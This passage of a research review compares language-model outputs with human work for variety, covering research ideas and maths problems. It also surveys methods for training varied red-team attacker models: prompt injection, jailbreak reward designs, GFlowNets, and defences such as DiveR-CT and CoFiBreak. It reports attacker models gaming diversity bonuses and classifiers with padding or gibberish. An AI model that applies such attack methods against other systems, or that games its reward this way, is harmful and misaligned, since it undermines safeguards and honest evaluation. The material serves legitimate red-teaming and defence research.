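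A second experiment by He, Wang and colleagues tests variety more directly. They ran the attacker with and without a reward for strategies unlike those it had already found. They split each run into five phases, trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested every defender against another unseen family of attacks. Without the reward, that family's success rate rose from 20% against the first defender to 25% against the last, while the training attacks grew closer to known strategies. With the reward, the success rate fell from 50% to 20%, while the training attacks moved away from them.

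Both trends fit the idea that training on varied attacks helps defenders. However, the last defender trained on varied attacks did no better than the first one trained on narrow attacks. Attacks from the unseen family succeeded 20% of the time against both. Attacks from later phases may also differ in strength, which would affect what a defender learns from them.

The strength of a defence also depends on what the defender learns to do with each attack. When He, Wang and colleagues added written reasoning to the first experiment's training, so that the model checked its actions against the user's request, average attack success across the five families fell from 19.6% to 4.2%. The adaptive attacker's success fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. Narrow data cannot fully explain the weaker defence if changing the training method removes so much of the weakness.

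Meta SecAlign fits the theory poorly, because it was trained on a fixed mix of attack templates yet held unseen fixed attacks to a 3.5% success rate on Qwen3-4B. He, Wang and colleagues' complete defence, which trains on varied attacks and uses written reasoning, reached 2.9%. The gap widened against adaptive attackers, to 12.5% versus 2.9%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rates against adaptive attackers were 5.0% and 3.75%. Training on templates can evidently give a model some general resistance, though perhaps not enough to stop an attacker that keeps trying. The written reasoning could account for part of the remaining gap.

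To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, an experiment must keep the number of training attacks fixed and change only how many kinds it includes. *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a study of jailbreaks by Dabas and colleagues, did this. According to Damianakis and Psounis, it found greater robustness to unseen attacks when the training set covered more skills. This is better evidence about cause than the rise from 25.7% to 30.7%. But the study concerns a different kind of attack, and its skills are not the techniques in PIAtlas, so it cannot show how much a defender would gain from AutoPI's extra coverage.

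Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on AutoPI's attacks, so the value of reaching 31 techniques instead of 22 is untested. A model trained on many simple attacks might still fail against elaborate combinations of the same techniques. AutoPI's successful attacks on its first pass through the list have a median of 31 words and use one or two techniques, while CtH's have a median of 219 words and usually combine several.

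Variety in training attacks should matter less for defences that restrict an agent's actions regardless of what it has read. Damianakis and Psounis tested three of these defences, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, by replaying successful attacks from both versions of AutoPI on 351 scenarios. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks still worked, though an attacker that adapted to the defences would probably succeed more often. The defences also lowered the agent's success at ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

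## Research ideas and test questions compared with human work

Damianakis and Psounis had a list against which they could count an attacker's techniques. Nobody has such a list for research ideas, so researchers compare a model's ideas with human ideas on the same subjects. The human ideas show which kinds of idea a model could have proposed but rarely does.

These studies compared people only with post-trained assistants, not with base models. The results therefore show how much assistants differ from people, but not how much of the difference comes from pretraining and how much from post-training.

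### Novel ideas that repeat

In the first large blind trial, reviewers rated a model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each on topics such as bias or factuality, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 experts scored them without knowing their source. On a scale from 1 to 10, novelty averaged 5.64 for the model's proposals and 4.84 for the human ones, a statistically significant difference.

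The model's proposals were the best of a very repetitive pool. For each topic, the system generated 4,000 short ideas and discarded any that had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with an earlier one. Only about 200 (5%) were left, even though the prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. The number of distinct ideas levelled off during generation, so another 4,000 attempts would have added few. The experts could not have noticed the repetition, because each read only a few proposals and the system had already removed the near-duplicates.

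The 5% does not show that models repeat themselves more than people do. Si and colleagues did not count duplicates among the human proposals, and they could not have made a fair comparison, because the share of duplicates rises with the size of the pool and no topic had more than 11 human proposals. Four thousand researchers writing about factuality would also repeat one another, though nobody knows how often. The novelty scores are limited too, because they compare the model's selected best ideas with researchers' fairly ordinary ones. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

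In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas were good in practice. They randomly assigned 43 of the proposals to researchers, who spent about 100 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. The table gives average scores before and after the projects.

| | 19 human ideas | 24 model ideas |
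|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The model's ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could easily be due to chance.

In this experiment, scores given to ideas before the work was done mostly correlated only weakly with scores given afterwards, and the model ideas that had seemed more exciting tended to produce less exciting papers. Although the experiment did not measure variety, it suggests that a laboratory can't reliably tell in advance which ideas will work, which gives it more reason to test different kinds of idea. A repetitive pool would do little harm if it contained a few good ideas and experts could pick them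 out by reading.

### The same literature for people and models

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave models roughly the starting point that human researchers had. They took 11,683 published papers, about half from three machine learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a model extracted the central idea as a motivation (why the work is needed) and a method (what to do about it). It also identified the earlier papers that had most directly shaped the idea, about six on average. Each of nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed one new idea in the same two-part form.

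GPT-5.4-mini gave every idea two labels. The label for the motivation names the kind of gap the work addresses:

- a contradiction
- a missing explanation
- assumptions that are too narrow
- missing evidence
- separate literatures that someone could connect
- a risk of failure
- a shortage of resources

The method label names the kind of contribution: synthesis, wider scope, greater robustness, formal derivation, measurement, a new artefact or system, or optimisation. Two of the researchers checked the labels on 150 ideas and agreed with most of them (kappa values of 0.84 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They could see the model's labels while they judged, which probably raised the agreement.

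| | Human ideas | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate literatures | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Contribution is a synthesis | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Normalised entropy of motivations | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Normalised entropy of contributions | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human mixture of motivations, but more than a third of its ideas would need a different label to match it. Poor quality alone does not explain the models' narrow range of motivations. GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific and less generic than the human ones, yet about 47% of Claude's ideas proposed to connect separate literatures.

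For two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Chen and colleagues also summarized each idea in one sentence and recorded its main verb. The models were much more likely to propose joining two methods, with "integrate" as the verb in 34.2% of their ideas and 2.35% of the human ones. People were much more likely to propose changing one part of an existing method, with "replace" as the verb in 9.13% of their ideas and 0.92% of the models'.

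The difference was greater in machine learning, where 14.0% of human ideas set out to connect literatures, compared with 58.7% to 82.3% of model ideas. For *Nature Communications* papers, the shares were 10.2% for human ideas and 24.3% to 54.2% for model ideas.

Each model proposed one idea for each set of papers, so these entropies measure how its ideas vary across thousands of different requests, not how much its answers to one request differ. A model whose first idea always connects literatures might suggest a measurement study as its fifth. The human figures also pool the work of thousands of research groups, and a single researcher could favor one kind of idea as strongly as a model does. Pooling several models in the same way would not add much variety here, because all nine set out to connect literatures at least 47% of the time, and any mixture of them would too.

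The models' ideas also resembled one another in content. Ideas that Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated from the same abstracts had an average cosine similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.72 between the human idea and Qwen's and 0.78 between the human idea and DeepSeek's. Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAFix*, found a similar convergence between models on design problems, even though some prompts made individual ideas more original. In the study by Chen and colleagues, some of the distance from the human ideas may come from the procedure, because the human ideas came from finished papers, which contain details that nobody could guess from earlier abstracts.

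### The effect of the instructions

The prompt may have encouraged the models to connect papers. It described the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas from existing literature" and instructed it to synthesise the research gap in the motivation. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with neutral verbs. The share of ideas that connected literatures fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B and rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the choice of verb had little effect.

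However, the neutral prompt still gave the model several papers, told it to use only those papers, and asked for one coherent idea. Connecting the papers is an obvious way to do that. The human researchers had no such restriction and, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, could draw on a failed experiment or a conversation with a colleague. On a sample of 1,000 cases, replacing the abstracts with summaries of the whole papers increased the number of ideas that connected literatures from 456 to 551 for Qwen3-8B and from 489 to 521 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A trial with only one earlier paper would show how much of the tendency to connect papers comes from the task.

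### Whether published papers are a fair reference

Published ideas have been filtered in two ways that the models' ideas have not, since researchers abandon projects that fail and reviewers reject others. If proposals to connect literatures fail or get rejected more often than other proposals, people's unfiltered ideas would resemble the models' ideas more than published ideas do.

A short calculation shows how strong the filter would have to be. Suppose people's raw ideas connected literatures 47.1% of the time, like the lowest of the nine models, and selection alone reduced that to 12.1%. Comparing the odds before and after gives

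(0.471 / 0.529) / (0.121 / 0.879) ≈ 6.5

Other kinds of ideas would need to be, on average, 6.5 times as likely to be published, which is hard to believe. For *Nature Communications* papers and the model with the lowest share there, the same calculation gives a more plausible 2.8. Selection could therefore explain much of the difference in the natural sciences, but probably not in machine learning.

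Another problem is that researchers often settle on a motivation after they have seen their results, so a project that began as "combine these two methods" may appear in print as the repair of a particular fault. The extraction step could add to this, because it focused on each paper's innovation and its departure from earlier work. Human proposals written before any experiments would be a better reference. Si and colleagues collected 49 of these, and labelling them with the two lists as a check would take little work, although the sample is small.

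Other features of the study make the models seem more similar to people than they are. Chen and colleagues chose the earlier papers with the published idea in mind, which gave the models a hint. Some of the published papers may also have been in the models' training data.

This last possibility would also complicate a base-model comparison, because a base model could continue the list of abstracts with the real paper from memory and would then seem to have human taste. Researchers could avoid this by using papers published after the model's pretraining data was collected. Chen and colleagues use "base model" in one table, but they mean an assistant with its reasoning mode switched off.

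### Longer reasoning and missing hypotheses

In the two models that Chen and colleagues tested, reasoning at length before answering made the motivations behind the models' ideas less varied. With reasoning on, the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that connected literatures rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, and the entropy of its motivations fell from 0.658 to 0.481. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed in the same direction but by less, with the share rising from 52.2% to 59.1% and the entropy falling from 0.683 to 0.620.

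The entropy of contributions also fell for both models over the whole set of papers, but for the *Nature Communications* papers alone it rose slightly, from 0.635 to 0.657 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.652 to 0.680 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reasoning narrowed the motivations for the proposed research more consistently than the kinds of research proposed.

A much larger survey suggests the opposite. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models without reasoning produced a narrow cluster of ideas, while reasoning models covered a wider range of hypotheses.

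Both results may be right. A model can propose many different hypotheses and justify nearly all of them by saying that two literatures need connecting. In that case, the survey would show variety even though Chen and colleagues' labels show repetition. Switching reasoning on and off in the same model isolates its effect more cleanly than comparing reasoning models with other models, since those tend to differ in size and age as well. But two models are too few to settle the question.

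The survey also reports that none of the models proposed a null hypothesis (the claim that an effect does not exist) without being asked to, whereas human scientists did so more freely. Generating more ideas does not fix this kind of gap.

Scientists' ratings could make the problem worse if developers train models on them. The raters in Evans's survey preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued probable ideas over novel ones. This resembles the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues found in ratings of ordinary answers. Evans reports that a reward model trained on the scientists' ratings predicted them up to 27% better than leading general models did. Such a model would presumably also score familiar ideas higher.

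### The range of topics across science

Narrow suggestions would matter more if many scientists acted on them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate when they were exploring new directions, but usually supplied the idea and asked for criticism or refinement when they were developing a specific question. Any narrowing is therefore most likely at the start of a project. Most of the messages weren't about choosing topics, as reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific use.

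Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for narrowing in published research. They used a classifier to find 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. They then used an encoder to turn each paper into a vector, and measured the diameter of the region that a sample of papers covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that did not, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of their subfields.

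Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that researchers crowd around popular problems without building on one another's work. Individual scientists still have good reason to use AI, since those who did published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not.

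Little of this evidence is about language models. Most of the period studied predates them, and the common methods included support vector machines and image-recognition networks. Hao and colleagues describe their results for the years since ChatGPT as preliminary. They suspect that the range of topics narrows mainly because scientists use AI where large datasets already exist. That would happen even if every AI model had perfectly varied outputs.

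Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their observational data cannot show that AI caused the difference. Scientists who adopt AI may already have been working on crowded topics. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, which could bring their vectors closer together even if their subjects were equally varied. Comparing AI papers with other papers also cannot show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and any new topic they touched would have widened the overall range. The classifier works from titles and abstracts, so it misses scientists who ask a chatbot for ideas and never mention it, which is the use most relevant to this report.

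Evans's analysis of 39 million papers comes closer to that use because it compares the years before and after ChatGPT's release. Claims of no effect became much rarer afterwards, and the range of ideas narrowed. The drop in claims of no effect fits the survey, in which models never proposed a null hypothesis unprompted. But the comparison also reflects other changes in those years, such as in funding and the topics that journals favoured.

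AI can also widen the range of topics scientists study when it supplies missing data. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied the effect of AlphaFold, which predicts proteins' three-dimensional structures. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. This supports Hao and colleagues' view that data availability determines where scientists use AI. Early-stage drug development has not yet shifted to the less-studied proteins.

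### Mathematics problems

Test questions are easier to compare than research ideas, because a checker can tell whether a question makes sense and has an answer. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,477 practice problems from 20 units of a published school mathematics curriculum with problems that six models wrote from descriptions of the same units. Three other models checked both the human and generated problems, people settled disagreements, and the researchers kept only the clear, solvable and relevant ones.

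Within a unit, the average cosine similarity was 0.35 among human problems and 0.49 to 0.74 among the models' problems, which is 41% to 112% higher. Tan and colleagues report 51% overall, but that figure also covers a second task, writing feedback on pupils' essays. Replacing names and numbers with placeholders reduced the difference for mathematics to between 17% and 60%, so a fair part of the human problems' greater variety came from those details.

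Computation also made up a larger share of the models' problems (81%) than of the human-written ones (about 49%). Less than 1% of the models' problems required pupils to analyse someone's reasoning, and less than 1% required them to connect two representations, such as an equation and a graph.

This imbalance can distort a test result. Suppose a pupil, or another model, answers 95% of computation problems correctly and 60% of all others. The score would be about 77% on a test with the human mix of problems and 88% on one with the models' mix, even if neither test contained a faulty question.

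The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human problems come from the ends of different lessons, which curriculum writers plan so that each unit practises a range of skills. The models received one description for the whole unit and wrote each problem without seeing the others. A human teacher who wrote hundreds of separate problems from the same paragraph might also resort to computation problems.

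Two of the remedies that Tan and colleagues tried reduce this disadvantage by having the model write 20 problems in a single reply. One, verbalized sampling, also asks for each problem's probability, while the other asks for problems that reflect different teaching values. Measured by embeddings alone, the problems that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote with either prompt were about as varied as the human problems, with an average similarity of 0.34.

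The variety of task types improved much less. Across the models, the prompts reduced the share of problems that required computation from 81% to 64%, still well above the human 49%, and hardly changed the share that required analysis or connection. For the two strongest models, replacing names and numbers with placeholders removed 25% to 51% of the improvement in Self-BLEU, so much of the new variety in wording came from different names and numbers. The weaker models improved less, and for some of them Self-BLEU got worse.

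Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on the human problems from half the units and tested them on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average similarity from 0.53 to 0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.74 to 0.57 for Qwen2.5 7B. Direct preference optimisation, with human problems as the preferred answers and model problems as the rejected ones, also lowered similarity, but only 76% of the problems Llama wrote afterwards were solvable.

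After either kind of training, 96% of acceptable problems still required pupils to compute or construct something, such as a plot, even though only about half of the curriculum's problems are computation. Training on varied human examples therefore does not guarantee varied output. Several hundred examples may be too few to change the kind of task a model generates, even if they are enough to change how the task is worded.

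### Software tests and questions for other models

None of these studies covers software tests or questions written to evaluate other models, and mathematics problems are only a rough substitute for either. Software testers could compare models with people without any labels, because they can measure how much of a program's code a set of tests runs. They could ask a model and a human programmer to write 50 tests each for the same program, then compare the code covered and the faults found.

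Counting faults would be essential, because a test can run a line of code without exposing a fault in it. Suppose a program that calculates the number of days between two dates mishandles 29 February, and a model writes 50 tests for it using ordinary dates from different months. The tests look different and may run every line of the program, but none would expose the fault.

Test questions for another model are harder to assess for coverage, because nobody has a full list of the ways the model could fail. Comparing them with questions written by people helps, but people overlook things too, and the comparison will show no difference on a subject that both the people and the models neglect.

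### Discoveries despite narrow ideas

If models' ideas are so narrow, their discoveries in 2026 need explaining. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, and people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, solved on 20 November.

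A narrow source of ideas should do the least harm in fields like mathematics, where the problem is fixed in advance and a computer can check a finished proof, so a model can try many times. An approach that comes up once in 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000 attempts and is almost certain to appear in 10,000. If a laboratory can run only 20 experiments, the chance that such an approach is among them is 2%.

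Mathematicians also chose the open problems. Solving them shows that AI systems can find new answers, but does not test whether they would ask a wide range of new questions, which is what Chen and colleagues measured. The models behind the proofs are also newer and stronger than most of those compared with humans on idea generation, and nobody has measured how varied their proposals are. The results that djbinder describes are strong evidence that a narrow range of ideas need not prevent discovery when the questions are given and answers are easy to check, but much weaker evidence about choosing what to study in biology or medicine.

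In experimental science, the main obstacle may be testing ideas rather than coming up with them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to testing and checking. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, likewise reports that AI is helping less in the laboratory.

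A growing backlog of hypotheses could make diversity less valuable or more valuable. A scientist with more good hypotheses than time to test them gains little from a model that suggests more, however varied they are. But if models supply a growing share of the backlog, testing near-copies wastes laboratory time that is increasingly scarce. The survey fits either case, because a growing backlog alone does not show how many of the hypotheses came from models or how similar they are.

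## Trials of diversity rewards for attackers

Attacker models are easier to retrain than models that generate hypotheses, and several groups have trained them to produce attacks that are varied as well as successful. Some add a bonus for attacks unlike earlier ones, and others change the training objective so that a varied set of attacks scores highest. They mostly compare the result with an attacker trained only for success. Their experiments therefore test whether these methods reduce the lack of diversity caused by attacker training, and show little about any that remains from pretraining or post-training.

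### Bonuses for new wording and new meaning

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, proposed the design that later groups use as their baseline. The reward for an attack x is

reward(x) = success score − β · KL penalty + entropy bonus + λ₁ · W(x) + λ₂ · M(x)

W(x) is the negative Self-BLEU of x against the attacks written so far in training, and M(x) is the negative cosine similarity of x to those attacks. Suppose attack A has a success score of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.8 to past attacks, and attack B has a success score of 0.6 and an average similarity of 0.2. If λ₂ is 1 and the other terms are equal, A gets a reward of 0.1 and B gets 0.4. Training then favours B until repeats of B fill the history and shrink its bonus.

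The attacker was GPT-2, a base model with only 137 million parameters. When the target continued film reviews, the curiosity-driven attacker elicited about as many toxic replies as one trained for success alone, and its attacks were more varied in both wording and meaning. Against two models tuned to follow instructions, it also elicited more toxic replies, which Hong and colleagues attributed to better exploration. Simpler methods did worse, as sampling at a temperature of 2.0 produced less variety than the curiosity bonuses, and a stronger KL penalty increased variety but made attacks less successful.

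These scores cover every attack written during training. An attacker that used one trick for the first half of a run and another for the second half would score well, even though its attacks at any moment were nearly identical. This is fine for a team that keeps all the attacks, but one that keeps only the finished attacker may get less variety than the scores suggest.

Hong and colleagues also found 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic from Llama 2 7B Chat, which had given none on an existing set of test prompts. The classifier was wrong about at least some of these replies, which weakens the result. The examples in the main text are harmless questions with odd rather than toxic replies. In one, the model declined to describe playing college football, saying it was not a real activity, and the classifier put the probability of toxicity at 51%.

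### Success as a threshold

DiveR-CT, the method of Zhao and colleagues, keeps the bonuses but stops maximising success. It maximises the diversity terms on the condition that the average unsafe score of the target's replies reaches a threshold d. In training, this becomes

reward(x) = diversity terms + λ · (unsafe score − d)

where λ rises while the average is below d and falls towards zero while it is above. (A similar condition keeps the attacks readable.) Once the attacks are unsafe enough on average, training can concentrate on variety. The method does not quite treat all sufficiently unsafe attacks alike, though that was the aim. Whenever λ is above zero, a higher unsafe score still earns more.

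Zhao and colleagues also changed the bonus for meaning, because an attack's average similarity to the whole history barely rises when the attacker repeats it. For example, if an attack has a similarity of 0.1 to 10,000 earlier ones and the attacker repeats it 100 times, its average similarity rises only to 0.11, so it keeps nearly all of its bonus. DiveR-CT instead compares each attack with its 16 nearest neighbours, so after 16 copies the average similarity is 1 and the bonus is at its lowest.

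The table gives averages over three runs against a small instruction-tuned GPT-2, grouped by success rate. Higher values mean more variety among the successful attacks.

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety of wording | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Curiosity-driven | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Curiosity-driven, less weight on success | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
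| DiveR-CT, lower threshold | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Curiosity-driven, least weight on success | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, lowest threshold | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Rewarding variety at all brings by far the largest gain and lowers the success rate by less than two points. After that, the curiosity-driven attacker's success rate falls by half, while its attacks become more varied in wording but no further apart in meaning. DiveR-CT's lead in embedding distance is small at every level.

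The last column deserves some suspicion because one of the paper's variants raised its score there by training directly on the average that the column reports. The variant kept the threshold but went back to comparing each attack with the whole history. Mean embedding distance rose from 0.391 to 0.411, while the study's three other diversity measures fell.

The threshold has clearer advantages in two other tests. Against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, which are harder to break, the curiosity-driven attacker's success rate collapsed because its fixed weights suited a weaker target. DiveR-CT raised its own weight on success and kept more of both success and diversity. When a second classifier, unseen in training, judged the attacks, the success-only attacker did much worse than under the original classifier. DiveR-CT held up better, so some of the gain from maximising success comes from fooling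 one particular classifier.

### Varied goals first, then varied attempts

Beutel and colleagues split the job in two. A language model first writes a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether the reply urges daily exercise. The attacker then receives one goal at a time, with a crude example attack, and another model checks the target's reply against that goal's criterion. During training the attacker makes five attempts in a row at each goal and sees its earlier ones. The reward is a product:

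reward = success × closeness to the example × difference from earlier attempts × length factor

The reward includes closeness to the example only for the first attempt, and difference only for later attempts. It multiplies these factors with the attack's success, so a highly original attack that fails earns almost nothing, as does a successful copy.

Difference here means 1 minus the cosine similarity to the closest earlier attempt, after removing the part of each embedding that encodes the goal. Suppose, as a toy example, that the first coordinate encodes the goal and the other two encode style. Attacks at (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so they look like near-copies. Without the first coordinate, their similarity is 0, so they count as completely different in style.

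The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers started from a model that followed instructions but had no safety training. These are the jailbreak results, averaged over three runs of each trained method:

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
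| Varied goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Repeated attempts, overall difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Repeated attempts, style difference | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last attacker has nearly ten times the style diversity of the one rewarded only for success, but its success rate is 17 points lower. Success in this table means any reply that a moderation classifier flagged, whatever the attacker's assigned goal. Measured against the assigned goals, success was 15% for single attempts and only 3% for repeated ones. The attackers had largely ignored their goals and pursued whatever the classifier would flag, so much of the variety that the first step supplied was lost.

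Prompt injection is a fairer test of the design because the goal's own criterion was the only measure of success there. The style reward raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62 and lowered success from 42% to 35%. Neither change is certain, because there were three runs and their results varied widely. An untrained attacker still had the most varied style, at 0.78, but succeeded 2% of the time.

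### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model trained to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, applied the idea to attackers, with the reward

R(x) = (toxicity score)^(1/β) · π₀(x)^(1/γ)

The first factor measures how toxic the target's replies are, as scored by a classifier. The second measures how probable the attack is under the original language model. The parameters β and γ set how sharply each factor separates good attacks from mediocre ones.

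Take three equally natural attacks with toxicity scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Plain reward maximisation and a GFlowNet aim for these shares:

| | Reward maximisation | GFlowNet, β = 1 | GFlowNet, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack scoring 0.4 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Attack scoring 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Attack scoring 0.6 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

At β = 0.01, another value that Lee and colleagues tried, the best attack gets practically all of the probability, so the objective allows variety but does not guarantee it.

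It is also closer to ordinary reinforcement learning than the table suggests. With γ = 1, the target distribution is exactly the optimum for training with a KL penalty of weight β, if the reward is the logarithm of the toxicity score. What differs more is the training. For each attack, the GFlowNet reduces the squared error

[ln Z + ln π(x) − ln R(x)]²

where Z is a learned estimate of the total reward over all attacks. An attack that the model produces too rarely for its reward has a large error, and training raises its probability. The attack can come from a store of old ones, so a rare success can keep influencing training without the attacker having to stumble on it again.

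In practice this was not enough against targets with safety training, where successes are scarce. Lee and colleagues therefore added a smoothing stage. They saved every sufficiently toxic and natural attack from the first stage, then trained the original model to imitate them, giving each attack equal weight. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the first stage took almost 42 hours and the second about two.

They trained attackers against Gemma 2B and then tried the attacks on ten other models:

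| Attacker | Success on Gemma 2B | Success on the other ten |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 98.5% | 90.8% on one, 0% on nine |
| Novelty bonuses | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 4.5% to 43.6% |
| GFlowNet with smoothing | 85.2% | 22.9% to 77.2% |

The success-only attacker had learned practically a single prompt, which was useless almost everywhere else. The attacker trained with novelty bonuses had the opposite problem. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, it had a higher embedding distance than the smoothed GFlowNet (0.85 compared with 0.68) but no successes. Hong and colleagues reported 196 successes against the same model, possibly because they used a different judge. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard, which might well have rejected replies like the one about college football.

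Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of Gemma to refuse each method's attacks. The copy trained on the smoothed GFlowNet's attacks resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers best, and no other copy could resist the smoothed GFlowNet. Lee and colleagues credit the diversity of its attacks, but its training set also contained far more working attacks than the sets from the novelty-bonus attacker and the plain GFlowNet. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the resistance came from the variety of the attacks or from the number that worked.

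Later work found plain GFlowNets fragile. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, blame the estimate of the normalizing constant Z, which is hard to learn over so many possible texts and can cause collapse. They compare attacks in pairs, so that Z cancels out, and ignore pairs whose rewards barely differ. With these changes and a filter for gibberish, the number of unique attacks rose from 17 to 134, with a success rate of 92%. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) reports high success in Turkish and English but also high similarity between attacks. It argues that the attacks' toxicity makes up for their similarity, but this is not true for a red team that wants coverage.

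### A diversity term in a general-purpose attacker

In 2026, Padmakumar and colleagues tested whether a diversity reward would further help an attacker that already received varied instructions. They first collected attacks from the untrained Qwen3-8B. During training, each new attack earned a bonus for low average similarity to that collection, weighted equally with the reward for success.

In one setting, Qwen3-8B served as both target and judge, and training lasted one pass through the data. Adding the diversity reward slightly lowered success on the kinds of goal used in training but raised it on new kinds. Successful attacks also became more varied, even compared with those of the untrained model. In the other setting, Gemma 3 12B served as both target and judge, and training lasted three passes. This had been the best configuration without the diversity reward, but with it, training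 collapsed and success was very low even on the kinds of goal used in training.

Each result comes from a single run, and the settings differ in target, judge and length of training, so the results can't establish which of these differences caused the collapse. The reward weights are one possible cause. The appendix lists a reward of 0.2 for a successful attack, although the main text gives 1.0 for the best configuration. If 0.2 is correct, an attacker could gain as much reward by lowering its average similarity by 0.2 as by succeeding.

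The bonus also has a design gap because it compares new attacks only with a fixed collection, not with one another. An attacker could earn the full bonus by repeating one attack that is far from everything in the collection. The varied instructions probably made that harder here, but without them, such a bonus could speed up collapse.

Song and colleagues varied the diversity weight more systematically for CoFiBreak, an attacker whose reward includes several diversity terms. Its success rate within five attempts on 30 goals was 100% with a light weight, 93% with the weight they chose and 73% with about twice that weight. A modest diversity bonus therefore need not lower the success rate much, but the right amount depends on the target, so a team that changes its target may have to tune the weight again or let it adjust as DiveR-CT does.

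### Gaming the bonus

An attacker can earn a diversity bonus without varying its attacks, as RL-Hammer did by putting irrelevant questions in front of the same message. Beutel and colleagues saw that adding arbitrary text easily increased measured diversity, so their reward includes a length factor. An attacker can also earn reward by producing gibberish. Kwon and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers give meaningless strings scores of around 0.2 to 0.3, which is enough to keep an attacker producing them when real successes are rare. Their filter sets the reward to zero if an attack's least predictable tokens are too improbable.

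A more general defence is to reward diversity only when an output is good enough. *Forty Shades of Blue* does this for ordinary answers, and CoFiBreak does it for attacks. When Song and colleagues set CoFiBreak's threshold to zero, embedding diversity rose from 0.26 to 0.32, the highest in their comparison, but first-attempt success fell from 67% to 41%.

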